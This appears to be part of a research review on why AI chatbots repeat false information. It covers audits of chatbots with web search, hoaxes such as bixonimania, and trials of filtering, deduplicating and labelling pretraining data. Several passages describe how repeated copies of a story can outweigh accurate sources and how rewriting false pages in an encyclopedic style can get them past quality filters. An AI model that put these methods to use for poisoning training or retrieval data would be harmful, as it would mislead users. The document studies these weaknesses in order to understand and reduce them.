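NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* compares leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Over that year, the chatbots adopted live web search, the share of questions they declined fell from 31 percent to zero, and the share of answers repeating a falsehood almost doubled, to 35 percent.

The share of correct answers must also have risen. If 35 percent is almost double the 2024 rate of false answers, that rate was about 18 percent. If all the other responses, apart from refusals, rejected the falsehood, their share rose from about 51 to 65 percent. The 31-point fall in refusals was therefore offset by a rise of roughly 17 points in false answers and 14 points in correct ones. NewsGuard's explanation, that chatbots now answer from whatever they find online, fits the timing, but the developers changed much else about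 their products during that year.

According to Euronews (2025), the newspaper *Les Echos* found that the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France and its president 58 percent of the time in English and 31 percent in French. Mistral attributed the problem to differences between assistants with and without web search. The higher rate in English would also fit a data void, since French media presumably cover such rumours more thoroughly than English-language media.

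Citations sometimes show whether a chatbot's answer came from its training data or from a web search. In a later test, NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered that more than a third of the population had signed, and cited a May 2026 article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Copilot cited a December 2025 article from a fake news site. A model whose training data ended before those articles appeared could only have found them by searching.

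### The tests of August 2026

The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a larger comparison, published in August 2026. Abu-Fadel reports that NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages, or 15 percent. NPR judged the search engines leniently. It counted a page as a failure only when all the relevant links gave false information, so a page with one accurate link passed even if most readers would have clicked on another.

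Every chatbot rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had shelled in June 2026. Because the event was so recent, any detailed correction most likely came from search. Retrieval can therefore make an answer more accurate or less accurate, depending on whether reliable pages exist. Retrieval did not prevent mistakes about sources. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, when it came from a video impersonating the magazine.

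The AI summaries that search engines place above their results failed more often than the links below them, although they still debunked most of the falsehoods. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, whereas Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google objected that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and that the questions were "rare". Their rarity is a fair reason not to treat the failure rates as typical of everyday use, but rare questions are also the most likely to hit a data void.

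The 7 percent is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 35 percent from a year earlier. NPR used different questions and apparently had a middle category, since roughly 18 percent of the chatbots' answers neither debunked a falsehood nor counted as a failure.

Abu-Fadel also describes a study of false narratives with little credible coverage, by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers. Models rejected 93 percent of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of the others. Fact-checkers do not choose claims at random, so their work may not account for the whole difference. Still, retrieving a fact-check could plausibly help a chatbot reject a false narrative. Unlike the models that Mayne and colleagues trained on flagged falsehoods, the chatbot would have the warning in its context while answering.

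The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested this more directly. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after.

Grok and one Gemini model first accepted false claims and later rejected them, citing the new articles. Retrieval can therefore change an answer quickly. But some of the corrections may be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, repeated answers from Gemini differed in 17 percent of cases.

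Other errors persisted after the fact-check. Two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was mayor. That denial may well come from training, because older pages would not describe him as mayor.

Full Fact did not state how many answers it checked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. The errors also provide little evidence about false text, because 27 of the 33 errors before publication concerned pictures or videos, such as a fake photograph of a broken aeroplane window. OpenAI objected that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, and had used a developer interface instead of the consumer product. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that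 its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the result cannot show how the website would have answered at first.

### How models weigh conflicting pages

A search often returns pages that disagree. In a January 2026 study, Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models prompts containing two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured the probability each model assigned to each version, then added invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

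The models ranked governments and newspapers above individuals and social media. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. To test what could overcome this ranking, the researchers paired a government table with a conflicting version from social media and repeated the social media version in different ways.

| How the prompt presented the social media version | Average change in the models' preference |
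|---|---|
| Two tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
| One table attributed to two accounts | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model came to prefer the social media version, but in the third the models still preferred the government's. Two copies from one account had almost as much influence as two from separate accounts, so the models were responding to repeated text much more than to agreement between sources. This is a serious weakness in a chatbot that searches the web, because the Pravda network posts material on about 150 sites, and several copies of one story in the search results could outweigh a single accurate report.

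Most models also chose a version even when they could say that the question had no answer. Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed nearly four fifths of the effect.

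The experiment deliberately left out much of what a real chatbot could use. Both versions were equally plausible, the models had no stored knowledge of the subject, and they chose between two options without reasoning first. Commercial chatbots may also remove duplicate pages before reading them. The result is most relevant to obscure subjects, where a model has no stored knowledge that would count against either version.

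### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They posted blog entries about it in March 2024 and later put two papers on a preprint server, with a lead author whose name means "lying loser". According to ThePrint, one paper contained the words "this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements included thanks to Starfleet Academy.

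Chatbots soon described the invented condition as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light.

KevinMD (2026) dates Copilot's answer to April 13, when only the blog posts were online. It dates the "paper" to March 15, but the mid-March text was a blog post, and the first preprint is dated April 26. This order of events rules out the usual account, in which chatbots relied on a fake scientific paper.

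Four weeks is also far too short for a developer to train a model on a new crawl and release it, so Copilot's answer must have come from live search or from the question itself. A model asked about "bixonimania" by name can produce a vague sentence about a rare condition without any source, and Copilot's sentence contains nothing specific. But Smithsonian magazine reports that some chatbots named the disease when asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. A chatbot would not produce the same made-up word by chance. If those answers also date from April, search is the only realistic explanation for them.

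Osmanovic Thunström herself emphasises training. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she planned the project around Common Crawl as the source of the models' data, though she also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. She recalls noticing "immediately" that the chatbots had picked up the blog posts, and that speed fits search much better than training.

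Answers from 2025 are harder to attribute because models released by then could have been trained on the posts and preprints, and because a peer-reviewed article had cited the fake disease as an emerging condition. The journal retracted that article in March 2026. In Osmanovic Thunström's own tests, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens.

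A handful of pages would probably have little effect on a model, because models retain little from a single mention. Experiments with planted medical falsehoods used thousands of articles. Several chatbots also began to give corrected answers soon after *Nature* reported the hoax in April 2026, which again suggests that they were using search. Testing models with search switched off, some with training data ending before March 2024 and some with later data, would show whether any of them had learned about the disease in training.

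Bixonimania is a nearly perfect data void. At first, no accurate page contradicted the blog posts, because nobody else had used the word. The case shows that a few false pages may be enough to make a chatbot with search give a false answer about an otherwise unknown subject. It does not show that training on the same pages would corrupt a model.

### A nonsense phrase from training data

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a stronger example of an error from training. The phrase sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist flagged it in a published paper in November 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in more papers and suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959. In that article, "vegetative" is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the next column, so software that reads straight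 across the page joins them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, investigated how the phrase had reached language models and traced the scanning error to two papers from the 1950s. They found a second origin in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, which probably mistranslated "scanning electron microscopy", since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

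The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers and recorded their continuations. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. A base model such as GPT-3 continues text from what it has stored, so the phrase in its output cannot have come from a web search.

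Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. The inference is reasonable, but they did not trace the phrase through the corpus used for GPT-3. GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so it may have retained a rare phrase that a smaller model would not. Finding the phrase in an open corpus and comparing models of different sizes trained on that corpus would help to separate these explanations.

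The researchers also gave the models text from the papers where the error began. Like DFRLab's completion test, this can show that a model has memorised the phrase, but not that it would mention the technique to a scientist who asks how to examine a sample.

It is also unclear how many of the papers got the phrase from a model. The 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3, and translation errors or copying could account for later ones. People also kept the phrase in circulation. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about one paper, a spokesperson said the journal's editor was "content" with the wording as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, any of which could end up in the training text of later models.

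## Trials of filtering the corpus

A developer could delete every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy", but that would also delete the articles that exposed the error. Most false statements cannot be found by searching for a phrase, because a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1932" looks the same whether it is true or false. Developers therefore filter for other properties, such as whether a page is in English, repeats itself or reads like a good explanation. These filters clearly raise scores on general tests, but their effect on factual accuracy is much less certain.

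### From web page to training text

Later filters still borrow from two public pipelines from 2024. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reduced 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text to the 3.8 trillion of DCLM-Baseline. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) turned 96 crawls into the 15-trillion-token FineWeb, then selected 1.3 trillion of those tokens as FineWeb-Edu.

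Both pipelines begin by extracting the text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies its own text version, but it retains many menus and other clutter. Li and colleagues compared extraction programs by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on the extracted text. Their core score averages 22 tests and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers. Training on Common Crawl's version gave a score of 20.7, and training on text from two stricter programs gave 24.1 and 24.5.

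Simple rules then remove whole pages. Penedo and colleagues blocked adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier rated as English, and dropped repetitive ones, which left about 36 trillion tokens. To find further rules, they compared a better and a worse version of one crawl and looked for statistics that differed between them. One resulting rule drops pages where 12 percent or fewer of the lines end with punctuation, and another drops pages made up mostly of very short lines. These two rules and a third on duplicated lines removed 22 percent of tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 percent. Because the rules measure only punctuation, line length and repetition, a hoax in full sentences passes all three, and an accurate table of election results could fail two.

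Penedo and colleagues applied those three rules only after deduplication, which removes copied pages. The software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers in any group match. For pages with a similarity of $s$, the probability of a match is

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14},$$

which is 77 percent at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8 percent at 0.85. The software keeps one page from each set of copies, chosen at random. If one site corrects a date in an article and another leaves the old version online, the pages are almost identical, and the wrong one is as likely to survive as the right one. Deduplication does stop an error from gaining weight through word-for-word copying, but it treats copied true statements in the same way and misses errors that people have reworded.

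Removing more copies did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all 96 crawls, they removed up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest ones. A model trained on the text kept from one old crawl did worse than a model trained on the text removed from it, because the kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. They therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, so an unchanged page could enter the corpus once for every crawl that collected it. This probably gives old pages more weight than new ones, which helps with facts that don't change but makes outdated answers harder to replace.

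The last step uses a classifier to separate a chosen "good" set from ordinary web text. OpenAI used one for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the good examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Li and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written instructions and answers, and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. They trained a fast word-based classifier on about 200,000 of these examples and as many random web pages, then kept the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores.

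For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, applied it to all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3.

### What the classifiers reward

The instructions to Llama list relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and suitability for teaching as criteria for awarding points, but do not mention accuracy. Llama might give a lower score for an error it detects, but a well-written lesson teaching the false claim that people use only ten percent of their brains meets every stated criterion.

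Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much a page's style affects its score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information unchanged. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 or 7 percent of pages (the paper gives both figures) that had been rejected were now accepted. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Some of the rise may reflect real improvements, such as the removal of clutter, but a propagandist could use the same method to get false pages past the filter.

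The original ratings were partly at fault. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

The DCLM classifier favours a different style. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the classifier's examples of good text are mostly instructions and answers to questions, with little encyclopedic prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier in the same way and found that it gave near-zero scores to many well-written, informative pages, possibly because it had learned to reject the format of news articles. If so, the filter removes some of the web's more carefully checked text.

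Li and colleagues also tried filters that come closer to selecting reliable sources, but the resulting models did worse on general tests. In models with 7 billion parameters, using Wikipedia as the good set gave a core score of 35.7, against 41.0 with the instructions and Reddit answers. In smaller models, keeping the pages with the most important incoming links lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1. Adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and other selected sources to DCLM-Baseline also lowered it, from 31.1 to 29.9. A developer who follows such scores may discard reliable text without measuring the effect on accuracy.

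Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an analysis first posted in 2025, explain why these classifiers do not simply find more text like the good set. An ideal classifier ranks a document $x$ by the ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two probabilities measure how common such a document is in the good set and on the web. Suppose that short explanations make up 2 percent of the good set and 1 percent of the web, while worked exercises make up 0.5 percent of the good set and 0.01 percent of the web. The ratios are 2 and 50. The filter prefers the exercises, although explanations are four times as common in the good set, because exercises are so unusual on the web.

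Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective samples. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose with selectivity. But for most good sets, the models trained on the most selective samples were worse at predicting the good set itself. Filtering seems to help mainly by removing unsuitable text.

Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a ranking measures quality. If one sample is cleaner than another, training on the cleaner one should give better predictions even on the dirtier one. Rankings by the amount of shuffled text mostly passed, but rankings by a classifier did not. They conclude that the classifier's "quality" is close to similarity in style or subject. True and false pages about the same vaccine can be similar in both style and subject.

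### General scores and factual recall

The gains from filtering are large on tests of school knowledge. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, which includes harder science questions than ARC-Easy. These tests require some factual knowledge, but they are multiple-choice, and reasoning and familiarity with exam questions also raise scores. None of the researchers' eight tests measures imitative falsehoods or closed-book recall of rare facts.

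The gains also do not show that FineWeb-Edu contains fewer errors. A sample of 350 billion tokens covers 27 percent of FineWeb-Edu but only 2.3 percent of FineWeb, so a page in both corpora was more than 11 times as likely to be in the FineWeb-Edu sample. Models recall repeated facts better, so this difference alone could raise scores on school subjects, even if the filter removed the same proportion of true and false pages.

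Other comparisons support the view that a model improves on whatever its filter favours. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher than models trained on DCLM on MMLU, ARC and another educational test, but lower on two tests of common sense. Li and colleagues found the opposite for MMLU, where models with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8 percent when trained on DCLM and 37.3 percent when trained on FineWeb-Edu. The teams' models or testing methods must explain the reversal, so a few points on MMLU are weak evidence about which corpus gives a model more factual knowledge.

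A closer measure of lost coverage is how well each model predicts Wikipedia articles on different subjects. Penedo and colleagues report this as perplexity, which rises as the model predicts the text less well.

| Subject of the Wikipedia articles | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Natural and physical sciences | 12.9 | 10.5 |
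| History by period | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Mass media | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| Arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted text about science and history better, but text about sport and entertainment much worse. Perplexity covers every word in an article, including ordinary phrasing, so it does not measure how many football results or film casts the model can recall. Still, the results match the mix of topics the filter leaves in FineWeb-Edu, which has more pages about education and history and fewer about film, business and travel.

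Developers cannot easily predict the effects of filtering from a corpus's apparent quality. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), academic and biomedical sources had some of the lowest quality scores, yet answers to academic and biomedical questions improved most after filtering.

Newer filters still use the same criteria. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) makes rating more efficient by grouping similar documents and having a language model rate samples from each group. But it reuses the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and none of its eight tests specifically measures truthfulness.

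### Unfiltered text with enough computing

Filtering seems most useful when a developer can train on only part of the available text, because every poor page then takes the place of a better one. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the effect of filtering when computing power is not the limit. They trained models of different sizes on small random samples of Common Crawl text from before 2023, for as long as training was useful, and compared the best results with and without filtering.

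They applied five filters from the DCLM pipeline to their smallest sample, which had about 670 million tokens. Li and colleagues had reproduced the rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus.

| Filter | Share of the text that remains |
|---|---|
| At least two occurrences of common English words | 50.4 percent |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3 percent |
| English only | 28.2 percent |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13 percent |
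| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1 percent |

The main measure was the average loss on three other collections: general web text, educational pages and AI-written text. Small models did better with filtering. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the four less strictly filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. A model with 1 billion parameters reached the lowest loss, 3.37, after training on unfiltered text.

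Filtering prevents a model from learning from the removed pages, even if it trains on the remaining ones repeatedly. The full DCLM pipeline left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

The advantage took longer to appear in larger samples. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten passes through one of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending these trends, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240-trillion-token collection would beat its RefinedWeb version at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times as much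 computing as the largest training runs, which they put at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. They also cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030.

The direction of this result is well supported within the range tested. When it might matter to developers is much less certain, because the estimate extends a trend from 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large. The full collection also contains more duplicates than a small random sample, and newer crawls contain far more AI-written text. The projection covers only the RefinedWeb rules, so it gives no crossover point for the stricter DCLM filter.

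A lower loss does not mean that a model is more truthful either, since the web text used for testing also contains false statements. Mohri and colleagues also report results on three question-answering tests, which followed roughly the same pattern with more noise, but these tests cover everyday reasoning and elementary science.

### Junk text and plausible falsehoods

Mohri and colleagues next added deliberately bad text to the 670-million-token sample. Some of it was random strings of made-up words. The rest was additional web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the sample.

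The junk hurt small models, but the damage shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the mixtures with shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the original sample after about 11 billion tokens, except for the one trained on the most junk, which was still improving. Shuffled pages can be useful because some associations survive, as when a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris". Large models also coped well with random strings, which contain no such information.

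A simple mathematical model suggests why. Suppose a network has room for $r$ separate patterns, and good text and junk together contain $\rho$ patterns, with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge \sigma_\rho$. If the different kinds of text never share the same inputs, the lowest possible error above unavoidable noise is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2.$$

A small network has to drop the weakest patterns in its training data, which may include useful ones. Junk data adds no error if the network is large enough to learn every pattern, because it can handle the junk separately.

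This reasoning fails for a plausible falsehood. The words "The capital of France is" are the same whether the page continues with "Paris" or "Copenhagen", so the model cannot tell the two kinds of page apart. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it reads the false sentence often enough, and they describe false text that looks just like good text as potentially harmful. Their junk-text results therefore provide little evidence about the errors in the experiments with planted falsehoods, where the false documents were fluent and on topic.

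They argue instead that such text is uncommon in Common Crawl. To check this, they took questions from four MMLU subjects, searched for pages with matching keywords, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages per question.

| Subject | Supports | Refutes | Related only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
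| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Pages that support the correct answer outnumber those that refute it by at least 12 to one. In the three science subjects, 6 to 8 percent of the pages that take a side refute the correct answer, and in world religions almost none do. If these proportions held everywhere, a model that gives its most likely answer would rarely repeat a falsehood.

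The sample is too narrow for that conclusion. Mohri and colleagues looked for subjects with very rare keywords, such as exam questions in medical genetics, and few people spread rumours about those. The proportion of wrong pages could be very different for popular health myths, celebrity gossip and war propaganda. Averages can also hide individual questions on which most pages are wrong. Mohri and colleagues call the study very brief and accept that models trained on unfiltered text probably learn some inaccuracies in rare cases.

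### When a filter improves the answer

In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues derive a condition for when filtering helps. They assume that a large, well-trained model does frequency matching, with the most similar training examples counting most. Let $p$ be the share of relevant examples that give the true answer, $k_T$ the fraction of those examples that the filter keeps, and $k_F$ the fraction of false ones that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the true answer by

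$$-\ln\left(p+(1-p)\frac{k_F}{k_T}\right).$$

The result is positive only if the filter keeps a smaller fraction of the false examples than of the true ones. If 60 percent of the examples for a fact are correct, the formula gives the following results.

| True examples kept | False examples kept | Share of true examples after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 60 percent |
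| 1 percent | 2 percent | 43 percent |

A strict filter can make answers worse if false pages fit the style it selects for more closely than true pages do. Even a good filter can improve the corpus only slightly when most of the text is already correct. If 95 percent of examples are true, keeping false ones at half the rate of true ones raises the true share only to 97.4 percent.

The formula's main weakness is that it depends only on shares. In the second row of the table, filtering would leave about five correct pages for a fact that started with 50. The formula predicts no change, but five pages might be too few for a real model to recall the fact.

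### Deleting contradicted claims

A filter could instead assess each claim separately. In an audit of Wikipedia by Semnani and colleagues, their system flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed contradictions in 23 of them. Deleting all 44 would also remove 21 facts with no confirmed problem.

Some of the 23 are probably also true. If the sampled fact is correct in about half of the contradictions, and all 21 unconfirmed facts are correct, the filter would delete about 12 false facts and 32 true ones, or nearly three true facts for every false one. Judging by the audit's totals, it would delete about 150 million facts if applied to all of Wikipedia.

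Filtering can also delete a true fact and leave the false claim that contradicts it. For example, one article gives an age for Lúcio Costa that conflicts with the birth date in another. If the birth date is right and the filter removes it, only the wrong age is left in Wikipedia. A filter that detects contradictions without determining which side is true removes true and false statements at about the same rate, so $k_F/k_T$ is close to 1, and the expected improvement under the formula of Mohri and colleagues is close to zero.

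Deleting both sides would prevent the model from learning the error from these pages, but it would also leave the corpus without the disputed fact. People could check a small number of flagged claims against outside sources, but not 150 million. A stricter threshold would cause fewer needless deletions but miss more contradictions. Even when the false side is correctly identified, rewriting it may be better than deleting it, since the rest of the sentence may be true.

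### Removing a whole topic

Filtering works much better at keeping a model from learning about a subject at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42 percent of pretraining documents. On questions about the removed subject, the models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

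A list of terms can identify a topic because documents about it share a vocabulary, but it cannot separate a false claim from its correction. A page that says a vaccine causes infertility and a page that denies it use nearly the same words. Removing both kinds of page would leave the model ignorant of the subject. That was the goal of filtering out biological threats, but a user who asks about vaccines needs a correct answer, and a model that tends to guess might invent a false one.

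O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the removed subject, but found no clear benefit over filtering alone. They suspect that the false documents, which a model had rewritten one at a time, were not consistent with one another. This fits the evidence that scattered errors mislead models less than coherent ones do. The researchers also suspect that general familiarity with biology raised scores on their tests.

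The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed topic when the prompt included a relevant passage, so filtering a topic out of the corpus does not stop a chatbot that searches the web from answering questions about it.

### The cost to rare facts

If a filter keeps one page in ten regardless of topic, a fact stated on thousands of pages will survive, but one stated on only a few may disappear.

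| Pages that state the fact | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 59 percent |
| 20 | 2 | 12 percent |
| 100 | 10 | Less than 0.01 percent |

Another 33 percent of the facts that appeared on five pages before filtering would be left on exactly one. A strict filter can thus reduce moderately rare facts to a single page, and models have difficulty retaining such facts.

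Real filters do not choose pages at random, so the losses depend on where a fact appears. A chemical property in a clear school lesson may be safer than the table suggests. The name of a deputy treasurer in council minutes is probably less safe, because all the pages that mention it are likely to be dry records that resemble neither a lesson nor a helpful Reddit answer. In the FineWeb-Edu instructions, Penedo and colleagues also told Llama to focus on school-level material, to avoid favouring highly technical pages. Specialised facts may therefore lose coverage even when their sources are excellent.

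More training compute does not restore a fact once a filter has removed every page that states it. This makes the results of Mohri and colleagues more relevant to sparse data than to false data, because their large models benefited from text that the filters would have discarded. However, they did not test whether the models recalled a larger number of rare facts. A direct trial would compare matched models trained with and without a filter on closed-book questions, with results grouped by how many pages stated each answer before filtering. It would also need to count the pages that gave false answers, since a filter could improve accuracy on a popular myth while removing the only correct page about a local official.

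## Trials of rewriting, labelling and reweighting text

Filtering out a page removes its rare facts along with its errors. Other remedies keep the page and change how a model learns from it. Developers can label the page with its source, have a stronger model rewrite it or score continuations of it, restate its facts, or adjust the probabilities of particular answers. Most trials of these methods measure general ability or recall of true facts. There is much less evidence that they stop models from repeating falsehoods.

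### Source labels

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used biographies of invented people to measure how much factual knowledge a model can store, counted in bits. For example, a birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits to record. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, and models that saw it 100 times stored about one. The researchers estimate that, at two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined contain.

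The researchers then diluted the useful biographies with "junk". This junk made up seven eighths of the training text and described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared in training. In some runs, the researchers put a special token before every useful biography, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph.

| Other seven eighths of the text | Label on useful text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no other text |
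|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | No | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 2 times lower |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | Equal |
| The same 1,000 people | No | 100 | Equal |

The junk consisted of sparse facts, each stated at most once, and contained no falsehoods. These sparse facts caused the damage, while facts repeated many times caused none. The experiment is therefore evidence that rare facts compete with one another for a model's capacity, but it provides little evidence about false text.

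Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that if developers put the domain name before every page, a model could learn by itself which web domains are rich in knowledge. This goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from an experiment with two kinds of text and a label that separated them perfectly. On the real web, a council's site consists largely of facts that appear nowhere else, so a label might teach a model to learn even less from it.

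Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels on real web text. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent, so that the model would also work without it. The domain names were part of the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. The table compares models with 1.6 billion parameters.

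| Training | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 35.2 | 36.1 | 55.7 |
| Standard, with an extra quality filter | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.0 |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 37.8 | 37.1 | 56.7 |
| With source labels, 160 billion tokens | 38.5 | 36.3 | 56.7 |

The labelled model matched the average score of a standard model trained on 50% more text, so labelling reduced the amount of training text needed at almost no extra cost. The evidence on truthfulness is weaker. The labelled model scored 3.3 points higher on TruthfulQA than the standard model trained on equally many tokens, but only 0.7 points higher than the one trained on more, so most of the gain could come from more efficient learning in general. The researchers ran each condition once, and with 817 questions in the test, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

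Labels made of random characters worked just as well as real domain names, so the model doesn't need to recognise "wikipedia.org". Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping related documents. The labels could still affect how much weight the model gives a source, since other experiments found that models can learn to treat meaningless strings as marks of reliability. A better test of this would place contradictory claims on labelled sites of known reliability and check which version the model gives.

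Real site names do affect answers once the model is in use. When the researchers put the address of a trivia site before the questions, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 54.7 to 60.9 percent. The address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, lowered it to 53.6 percent. Naming a good source in the prompt therefore seems to improve answers, although CommonsenseQA does not measure whether a model repeats popular myths.

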